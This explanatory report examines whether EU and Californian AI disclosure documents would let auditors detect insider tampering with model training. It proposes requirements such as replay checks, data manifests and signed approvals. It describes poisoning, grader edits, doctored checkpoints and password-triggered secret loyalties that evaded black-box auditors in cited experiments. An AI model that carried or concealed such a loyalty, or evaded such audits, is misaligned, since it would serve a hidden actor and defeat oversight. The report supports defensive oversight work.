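# What EU and Californian AI disclosure rules tell an auditor about how a model was trained

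## The rules, their documents and what they were written for

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies behind large AI models to write documents about them. Companies publish some of these documents online and give others to a regulator or to business customers. The documents cover matters such as the kinds of data a company trained on and the dangers it tested for. The law guarantees outsiders little other information about how a company made its model.

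Suppose an employee secretly altered a model's training so that the model favours one person's interests, or writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Would any document that the law requires help someone outside the company find out? This is a question about process integrity, which means that a model came from the declared training process and nothing else. Neither legislature set out to secure process integrity, so a document can serve its intended purpose well and still be no help in detecting such a change.

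### How a model comes to be, and where an insider could step in

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training sets. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the training process, from a junior engineer to senior management, or an AI system that the developer lets work on it.

The work starts with pre-training. The developer gathers text, code and images and filters out what it does not want. A program then has the model predict the next piece of each document and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This continues for weeks or months, over trillions of words. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mostly so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. An insider could add documents to the data, loosen a filter so that chosen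 documents get through, change the code that computes the adjustments, or restart the run from a doctored checkpoint.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text but is an awkward assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Each example affects the model more at this stage, so an insider probably needs fewer of them.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a human rater, a second model, or code that checks whether an answer is correct. An insider who edits the grader changes what the model learns without adding a data file, because the model generates the text it learns from. Even a detailed list of datasets would not reveal the edit.

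Finally, the developer picks a checkpoint and releases it by running it on its own servers or publishing the weights. Someone with access at this point could run one more short round of fine-tuning or swap the file. In practice, teams go back and forth between stages, merge checkpoints and use older models to write training data for new ones, so the effects of tampering with one model can carry over into later models.

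### Five documents

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops or commissions a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers have heavier duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

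SB 53's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a frontier developer is a company that trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties but not under SB 53.

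| Document | Legal basis | Who produces it | Who reads it | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Every provider, including those with open-source models | Anyone | Binding |
| Model Documentation Form | AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and (b), with Annexes XI and XII; Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice | Providers that follow the chapter; most open-source models are exempt | The AI Office on request; companies building on the model get part of it | The duty to document is binding, the form is a voluntary way to meet it |
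| Safety and Security Model Report | AI Act, Article 55; Safety and Security chapter of the Code | Providers that follow the chapter and have a model with systemic risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The duty to assess and reduce risk is binding, the report is a voluntary way to show it |
| SB 53 framework | SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Anyone, after redactions | Binding |
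| SB 53 transparency report | SB 53 | All frontier developers; large ones must include more | Anyone, after redactions | Binding |

The AI Office in the table is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act.

### What each document is for

Recital 107 of the AI Act states the purpose of the public summary. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law. They are not binding by themselves, but they are the best evidence of what the legislators wanted. According to recital 107, the summary should help people with a legitimate interest in the training data, above all copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. To that end it should be broad in scope and need not be technically detailed, and it should respect trade secrets. This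 is a reasonable design for a newspaper that wants to know whether a company trained on its articles, because the newspaper does not need a complete file list or proof that nobody altered the data afterwards.

Annex XI lists what a provider must document for the AI Office, and Annex XII has a shorter list for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Downstream providers need to understand what the model can and cannot do, partly to meet their own obligations under the Act. The AI Office needs the material for supervision. According to the commitment text in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Office may also request it on behalf of a national authority, for instance when that authority is checking a high-risk system that one company built on another's model. Supervision is the purpose closest to an auditor's. Annex XI does require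 the provider to describe how it trained the model, but an auditor would need to check that description against other evidence.

Article 55 of the Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) pointed out that the Act does not specify how. The Code fills this gap by having signatories identify the large-scale risks their model could pose, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and report all this to the AI Office in a Model Report before placing the model on the market. Tampering could be one source of such risks. The Code's security commitment comes closer to addressing tampering by insiders, but the dangers it names are unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of the model. An insider who alters a model without removing it may have been authorised to open its files,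 and so may not fall under any of these.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control. The framework describes how a large developer manages such risks in general, and the transparency report covers a particular model at release.

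SB 53 covers tampering outside these two documents, in its requirement that developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum lists unauthorised tampering that causes serious harm among those incidents. The duty applies only after someone has noticed the tampering and the harm has happened.

Both laws also apply mainly from release, when most of the chances to tamper have passed. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current wording, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. SB 53 requires a transparency report when the developer deploys the model. However, signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise safety and security measures throughout a model's life, including training. Still,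 readers of these documents mostly get an account that the developer wrote after training.

### Dates, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office began enforcing the rules on documentation, copyright, training summaries and systemic risk, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55.

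Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, so a model from early 2025 may lawfully still have no public summary in December 2026. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It left the obligations on general-purpose models unchanged, as the law firm Steptoe confirmed in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). It extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in uses such as recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators attributed the extension to late technical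 standards and late national arrangements for those systems.

Only one of the more than forty numbered changes in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, rewrites a paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models. It replaces Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Previously the AI Office and the Board made that assessment together. The new paragraph also omits the provision that allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. Articles 53 and 55 and the annexes that list what providers must document are unchanged.

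The Omnibus did enlarge the AI Office's role in a related area, the supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises these systems, and it has the power to inspect them.

### The Code's status and its signatories

Two of the five documents, the documentation form and the Model Report, come from the Code, which is voluntary, so their reach depends on who has signed it. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected them to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code's own objectives state that adherence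 is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and has to prove compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains.

Euronews (2025) counted about 26 signatories at the start, in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, but by September 2026 the list in its *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had fallen to 21. None of the eight companies no longer listed develops frontier models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code and remain on the list.

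xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. xAI therefore has to document its models under Article 53 without having promised to use the form. Meta signed nothing, on the ground that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and the Act binds it all the same. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are absent from the list too.

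Google signed with reservations, including a concern that some requirements could expose trade secrets. This concern matters for auditing because an auditor would first ask to see the training code, data lists and graders, which are among the things a developer guards most closely.

A signed document can still be false. In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter arguing that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, called on the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. Verifying these would be worthwhile, but it would not show an outsider whether someone had edited a grader halfway through training.

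## What attesting to a training process requires

To find an edited grader, an auditor would first need the developer's declaration, which is its written account of the training process, and then evidence to check it against. If the two matched, the auditor could issue an attestation. An attestation is a signed conclusion by an independent party, based on evidence it tested, that a stated claim meets stated criteria.

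### Attestation and its standards

Most of what AI developers publish is disclosure, meaning information that nobody else vouches for. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) pointed out that developers tend to make general and unverifiable claims about training data in model cards, the information sheets released with a model. Documentation, the records a developer keeps or hands over on request, can serve as evidence, but a regulator with a complete file still has only the developer's account. Model evaluation tests how the finished model behaves, regardless of how it was trained. Certification usually confirms that an organisation or product meets a published standard. A developer may hold a certificate for its data-approval procedure even though its staff skipped the procedure for one model.

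*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is accountants' general standard for attestations about matters other than financial accounts. Under this standard, misstatements can be deliberate or accidental, and they include omissions. A declaration that leaves out one round of fine-tuning therefore contains a misstatement even if every sentence in it is true.

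The standard provides for two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material misstatement. Limited assurance probably offers little protection against hidden tampering, because a brief examination is unlikely to reveal a careful insider's work. The IAASB does not allow a switch from reasonable to limited assurance merely because the auditor could not get enough evidence, so missing records alone would not justify one.

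The auditor also needs suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The developer trained the model responsibly" is not a reliable criterion, because two competent auditors could easily disagree about it, but they could both check whether every file that contributed to a weight update appears in the declaration. Criteria are complete if information prepared under them omits nothing that could reasonably affect its users' decisions.

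The IAASB normally presumes that criteria set by law are suitable, if they are relevant to what users need to know. So an auditor could properly attest that a developer had filled in a legally required summary according to the official template. But readers might take the signature as assurance against tampering, which the template was never meant to address.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

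Auditors need to examine how a developer made a model because evaluators cannot yet reliably find tampering by testing the finished model. Secret loyalties are probably the hardest kind of tampering to find. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to those who use, operate or audit it. The loyalty may become active only after a certain password, or the model may look for chances to help that actor in every conversation.

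The agenda cites an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a chosen actor under specific conditions. With a realistic amount of access, auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to tell them from normal ones. Questioning the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure. These loyalties were narrow, and auditors who can examine a model's internals might do better. It is not yet known whether current methods can instil broader loyalties.

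Inspecting the training data can miss problems too. Other experiments the agenda cites showed that behavioural traits can pass into a model through data that looks innocuous, even after filtering. An attacker could also split the poisoning between pre-training and fine-tuning so that neither part looks suspicious.

The people best placed to tamper with a model's training may be the ones in charge. *AI-enabled coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. It lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one of three risk factors and counts leaders of frontier AI projects among the likeliest plotters. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that senior executives and technical leads are a particular concern because they have direct access to the training infrastructure and can bypass security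 and monitoring. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds foreign hackers, ordinary employees and misaligned AI systems to the possible attackers.

Better records could also expose an engineer who plants a vulnerability for money, so the case for them does not depend on the coup scenario, a forecast that some readers will find far-fetched. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers sabotage as well as hidden loyalties, and calls for tamper-proof logs and auditable data records alongside tests of the model.

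### The claim, and why "nothing else" is hard

The claim that an auditor would have to sign is that these weights came from these inputs, this code and these decisions, and from nothing else. It is possible to state most of this exactly. Each training step takes the current weights, a batch of data and the optimiser state (running figures that the training program uses to size its adjustments), and computes new weights. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a valid step as

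(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimiser state, d for the batch and f for the declared update program. A step is invalid if the recorded result differs from what f produces. The claim requires that there are no invalid steps between the declared starting weights and the released ones, and that the declaration covers every program and every batch.

A declaration of how a model was trained has to include every step, because a single undeclared step makes it false. A summary such as "We trained on web pages, books and code" only has to be true, and it remains true even after an insider adds two hundred doctored files to the training data.

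Checking the listed items cannot reveal a missing one. A company's list of creditors, for example, can be accurate and still omit a loan, so financial auditors also search later payments for creditors who are not on the list. An auditor can use a model's weights for the same purpose. If the auditor starts from one checkpoint, applies only the declared data and code, and gets exactly the next checkpoint, then nothing undeclared can have affected the weights in between.

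Auditors normally disregard errors that are too small to matter, but the size of an omission from training data is a poor guide to its importance. Liu and Sharma cite research showing that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, so omitting even a few hundred files among billions could matter.

### Checking a run by replaying it

Repeating an entire training run would cost about as much as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a cheaper check, in which the developer gives the auditor a transcript of its data, code and periodic checkpoints. The auditor reruns a few segments and tests the rest more quickly. The quicker test works because a model temporarily fits its most recent training data better than other data. If a checkpoint does not show this for the data that supposedly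 preceded it, someone may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, the quicker test used 1% of the data, so it would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. That test cannot detect added data, because the auditor does not know which undeclared data to test for. Rerunning a segment of the training does reveal added data, but an attacker who adds a modest amount to a few segments will probably escape detection. The researchers acknowledged that their method could not yet detect inserted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

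Liu and Sharma narrowed this gap in September 2026. Their system adds a sealed entry to a record at every update, with fingerprints of the weights, optimiser state and data. It then replays a random sample of the updates. By replaying 1% of them, they caught data tampering with near certainty when it reached the levels that earlier research had found effective. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer than usual.

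They spread the altered data evenly over the run, though, and a short burst is harder to catch. If randomly replaying 1% of updates is the only way to expose an altered one, the chance of missing all k altered updates is 0.99^k, which is about 37% for a hundred altered updates and 99% for a single one.

An auditor could close this gap by replaying every step, but ordinary replays do not match the original run exactly. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. The auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an insider might hide a small change among them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed the discrepancies by fixing the order of every sum. Anyone can replay any step of the model's pre-training on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result, and many auditors can divide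 the run between them. Training was about five times slower than with optimised conventional software.

Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Its developers also published all its pre-training data, which a frontier company would be very reluctant to do.

### What software makers already record

Software companies have a related problem, since an attacker may alter a program while the company is building it. SLSA, an industry specification, defines a format for provenance records, in which a build platform documents how it produced a file. An in-toto statement, a standard wrapper for such records, ties the record to hashes of the finished files, as VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Engineers also call the signed statement an attestation,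 but an auditor would treat it as evidence, not as a conclusion.

The last column of this table extends the format to training by analogy.

| Field | What it records for software | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Hashes of the finished files | Hash of the released weights |
| buildType | The template for the build | The recipe for a training stage |
| externalParameters | Settings chosen by the platform's users | Settings chosen by researchers |
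| resolvedDependencies | Files that the build needed | Data, code, graders and the starting checkpoint |
| builder.id | The platform, including the hardware and people behind it | The training cluster and its operators |
| metadata | Run identifier, start and finish times | The same |

SLSA leaves two gaps when used to attest to a training process. At Build L3, its strictest build level, the settings in externalParameters must be complete, but the list of dependencies only has to be a best effort. Training data would count as a dependency, so an auditor would have to test whether the list of data is complete. Readers must also trust the build platform, including the people who run it. In training, those people are among the possible insiders, so an auditor would have to test whether the platform and its operators can be trusted.

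### The eight requirements

The following list is this report's synthesis of the standards and research described so far. No law or standard contains it, and someone else might divide the requirements differently.

An auditor first needs a *boundary*, which sets where the declared process starts and ends and which side activities it includes. Without one, an accurate log may cover only the harmless part of the work. In an extreme case mentioned by Choi and colleagues, a cheat declares that the finished weights were the starting point, leaving no training to explain. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that trains on a private dataset first and on the approved data afterwards. A signed scope statement would meet the requirement if it identified the starting weights, the released file and every run in between, including runs that only produced training data for others.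 Without such a statement, an insider could plant a backdoor in an older model that writes training examples for the new one.

The *inputs* requirement is about granularity, the size of the smallest unit that a document identifies separately. To replay a training step, the auditor needs the exact files used in it. A suitable artifact is a manifest that lists each file's hash and origin, the filters applied to it and its place in the training order. If the developer lists only dataset names, an insider can slip poisoned documents into a folder called "web crawl" and the name will still be accurate. A description of the contents is also not enough, because innocuous-looking data can pass on traits to the model trained on it. The manifest should also identify any model that wrote the data.

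The same files can produce different models, so the auditor also needs the *code and settings*, including the code version, configuration file, software libraries and random seeds. If an engineer added a line that raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) whenever certain documents came up, the manifest would still be correct, but those documents would have more influence on the model.

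*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes how to look for such changes in fine-tuning. The trainer seals figures on the model's errors and the size of each update, and the auditor uses them to choose which intervals to replay. Choosing intervals this way cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in tests with altered learning rates. It raised the time by 38% when the tampering consisted of skipped updates that did not show up in the figures, so an auditor should probably keep some checks random.

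*Feedback* needs its own record because the grader scores the model's attempts before the update. If an insider edits the grader, the program still computes new weights from the false scores as declared, so replaying the update would not reveal the change. The auditor would need each version of the grader, the instructions to human raters, and the model's attempts with their scores in order to regrade a sample. When the grader is a model, it needs its own training record. The secret-loyalties agenda cites Bowers and colleagues (2026), who found that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor into a classifier used as a safeguard.

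*Lineage* is the unbroken record that links each checkpoint to the one before it and the last one to the released weights. Without it, someone could restart a crashed run from a doctored checkpoint, or add a short round of fine-tuning after the last log entry. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, a jump from one run to another caused an unusually large change in the weights, but a brief fine-tune might not. The record is usually a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) adds protected hardware that can prove which operation produced which output. Lineage is harder to establish for merged models, and *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers make models, leaves provenance across model combinations to future work.

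A perfect replay shows that the records match the weights, but not that anyone responsible agreed to what the records contain. That is why *authorisation* is also needed. If an insider enters a poisoned file in the official manifest, the records will still match the weights. To catch this, the auditor needs signed approvals for every dataset, code change, grader change and restart, each from someone other than the person who proposed it, and access logs to compare them with. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict controls on access to the training pipeline that apply to executives too. Otherwise a chief executive could have a dataset added as a routine quality fix. The approvals should also show when an AI system proposed or reviewed a change, since a second copy of the same model provides little independent review.

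The timing of records matters because a transcript is not hard to fake once a run is over. An insider could finish a poisoned run and then construct a clean-looking history that ends in the same weights. An auditor cannot tell from the model alone whether the history is real. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that tests on a finished model can neither reliably confirm nor refute that training used a specific data record. The trainer therefore has to commit to the data before training.

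Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the hashes of all the training data. The seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If anyone later changes a single bit of one document, the seed produces a different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints. The scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist in advance. In that case, a developer could at least commit to the tasks and the grader before the run and seal the scores as they are produced.

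*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends a simpler artifact, an append-only log that receives the hashes of the datasets before training starts. The IAASB lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them or the engagement is about genuineness, so an engagement on process integrity should make genuineness part of its subject.

The last requirement is *access to evidence*. The auditor has to be able to choose what to test, because the developer could otherwise present flawless logs of the main run and leave out a fine-tune on another cluster. The IAASB suggests that auditors seek the client's agreement in advance to provide all relevant information it knows of, anything further the auditors request, and unrestricted access to staff. For a training audit, the agreement should also cover an environment in which the auditor can replay training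 steps with the real weights and data.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle let an auditor verify training without exposing the secrets developers will want to protect. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge that proving the full training process would take too much computation to be practical for large language models. In their less demanding method, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint and the auditor then challenges it with text of the auditor's choosing, so the computation required does not grow with the length of training. But this tests the claimed outcome of training, not the individual steps, so it cannot rule out an undeclared step.

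### How much assurance auditors could offer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels cover safety and security generally, but they differ sharply in what an auditor could learn about training. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates reflect expectations in January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Evidence about training | What could escape | Feasible |
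|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements about its training processes | Undisclosed training runs; any intentional concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, subsets of data, records of compute use | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Training data, detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
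| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Completely new evasion techniques | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2 the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. That is reasonable if the worry is sloppiness, but it does not suit process integrity, where a senior manager may be deceiving the auditor.

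AAL-3 comes closer, because the auditor follows all major training runs and can examine any area of concern. But the example conclusion for this level only rules out undisclosed runs above an agreed size, and a harmful fine-tune could be much smaller. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect relatively small hidden runs by a company determined to cheat. Verifying the "nothing else" in the claim therefore seems to require AAL-4 if top management is under suspicion, while AAL-3 with full replay might be enough against a single rogue engineer.

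### Honest records of a harmful process

The main objection to attestation is that even perfect records cannot show that the declared process is benign. A developer could openly instruct its graders to reward answers that favour its owner, and an auditor could truthfully attest that the developer followed that process exactly. Harmful behaviour can also arise without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that explanation is right, even a complete training record would have shown no tampering.

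An audit can make the auditor certain which data the developer used. Donaghy and colleagues concede that an audit does not remove biases, but say it lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present. This slightly overstates what an audit can do, because if harmless-looking data can carry traits, reading it will not reveal every bias it may cause.

Attestation makes it harder to keep a loyalty secret. Someone who wants to instil one must either declare its cause, which a reviewer may notice, or leave it out and risk exposure when the training is replayed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with open loyalties, whereas secret ones are designed to evade all three. Attestation works only if someone independent reads and understands the declaration. If the only reviewer is the person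 who instilled the loyalty, it can stay secret even when every step is on record.

Evaluators would still have to test the model's behaviour. If they found something odd, a complete declaration would let them search the declared data, code and graders for the cause without wondering whether there was an undeclared fine-tune.

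## The EU public summary of training content

Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, however small the company or the model, so an outsider checking how a model was made would probably start there. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Providers must use this template but may add information it does not require.

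The Commission wrote the template after a consultation that drew over 430 responses. According to the explanatory notice, the summary is meant not only for copyright holders but also for people whose personal data ended up in a model, researchers, and companies that want to know whether someone trained on their model's output.

### What providers must fill in

The template begins with general information, including the model's name and version and the date it reached the EU market. If the provider made the model by modifying a general-purpose model already on that market, it also names the original model. The provider then ticks a range for the amount of training data in each modality (type of data). The ranges for text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

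| Modality | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range | Width of middle range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | 10,000-fold |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | 100-fold |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | 100-fold |

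Providers report the amount of training text as a broad range, so a company that trained on 2 billion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion. The highest range has no upper limit, and small models now reach it. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in the same text range as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If someone added 5 trillion undeclared tokens to a dataset of 12 trillion, the reported range would not change. Providers may also leave "dynamic" datasets out of the estimate.

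The second part of the template covers data sources, starting with public datasets, which third parties have compiled and anyone can download for free. The provider has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data it used in that modality. A general description is enough for smaller datasets. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, for example, the threshold is 300 billion tokens.

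Providers only have to name public datasets that each make up more than 3% of the public data used for a modality, so no provider has to name more than 33 per modality. A provider that used 40 public datasets of equal size for one modality would not have to name any, since each would make up 2.5%. The Commission does not allow providers to split a large dataset into pieces that fall below the threshold.

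An attacker's contribution would be much smaller than any of this. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents would total 250,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold in the example. An insider could also hide the documents inside a dataset that the provider does name. The template treats a filtered dataset as the same dataset, so a provider that filters Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, still reports "Common Crawl". If the provider used only part of a large dataset, it describes in general terms how it selected that part.

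For data licensed commercially from rightsholders, the provider only has to say that it has such licences and tick the modalities. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know about the licences because they signed the contracts. For other private datasets, such as those bought from data brokers, the provider names the main ones if they are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.

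Providers must give more detail about data they crawled from the web themselves. They must name their crawlers, explain how the crawlers behave (for instance, whether they respect paywalls), and give the months in which collection started and ended. They must also list the top 10% of crawled domains by the amount of content taken from each. A provider that crawled 5 million domains would list 500,000 of them.

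Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The 1,000 limit applies once a company has crawled more than 20,000 domains, so one that crawled 5 million would list only 0.02% of them. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports some confusion about the scope of the 10% rule. The European Commission's FAQ refers to the top 10% of all domains, which suggests a tenth of the domain names rather than the sites that supplied a tenth of the content.

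Ranking domains by size makes sense for publishers, because the sites with the most content at stake come first. It is less useful to an auditor, because someone who sets up a website to plant poisoned documents doesn't need to make it large. An auditor may also learn little from a listed domain. A code-hosting site, for example, is one domain but can hold millions of files from unconnected people.

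Providers answer two yes-or-no questions about user data, one on conversations with the model and one on their other products, and describe those products in general terms. They name the models that generated any synthetic data if those models are on the market. For other models, they give some information, including a general description of the training data where they know it and readers need it to exercise their rights. Everything else goes under "other sources", including scanned books and data that the provider paid people to label.

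In the last part of the template, on data processing, providers explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and what they did to remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. A general description is enough here too.

### What the template does well

The summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training through alignment to fine-tuning. Open Future, a think tank that had published its own blueprint for the template, welcomed this scope in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. A summary of only the pre-training data would omit the stages in which an insider probably needs the fewest examples.

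The template's categories also cover all possible data, because anything that fits nowhere else belongs under "other sources". A truthful "no" therefore rules out a whole category. For example, if a provider truthfully answers that it used no user data, the training set contains no doctored chat logs. The template thus addresses, at the level of broad categories, the "nothing else" in the claim that an auditor would have to sign.

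But the largest developers rarely answer "no". Maynard tracks six categories of sources in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and says that xAI reported using all of them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers yes to every question about whether the company used a source. Any file that an insider added to these models' training data would fall into a category that the company had already declared.

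The requirement to name the models that generated synthetic data is probably the most useful one for detecting tampering, since traits can pass from one model to another through innocuous-looking text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models the company used. If someone discovered a hidden loyalty in GPT-5.5, outsiders would know that GPT-6 Astra needed checking too. However, OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models that it does not name, which the template allows for models that are not on the market.

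### What it leaves out by design

The European Commission explains that it wanted to keep confidential exactly how providers curate data and train their models. It deliberately limited the summary to protect trade secrets, and several of the omissions matter to an auditor.

Providers do not have to disclose how much of the training data came from each source. Maynard points out that a company that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset. The proportions affect what a model learns, and an insider could change them without adding a file, for example by having the training program repeat one small dataset fifty times.

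The summary also omits individual works, the names of licensed datasets, and the provider's methods of selecting data. Its section on illegal content explicitly excludes selection meant to make the model more capable, but an insider can let chosen documents into the training data by loosening this kind of filter.

Providers also do not have to disclose AI models they use to clean or enrich data. For example, a provider that uses a model to write image captions does not have to report the captions as synthetic data or name the model. The notice does not make clear where cleaning ends. A model that fixes formatting is presumably exempt, but one that rewrites whole web pages in a clearer style could count as either cleaning data or generating synthetic data. This exemption may matter more than the missing file list, because a cleaning model can process a very large share of the data, and an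 insider who tampered with the model could influence all of it.

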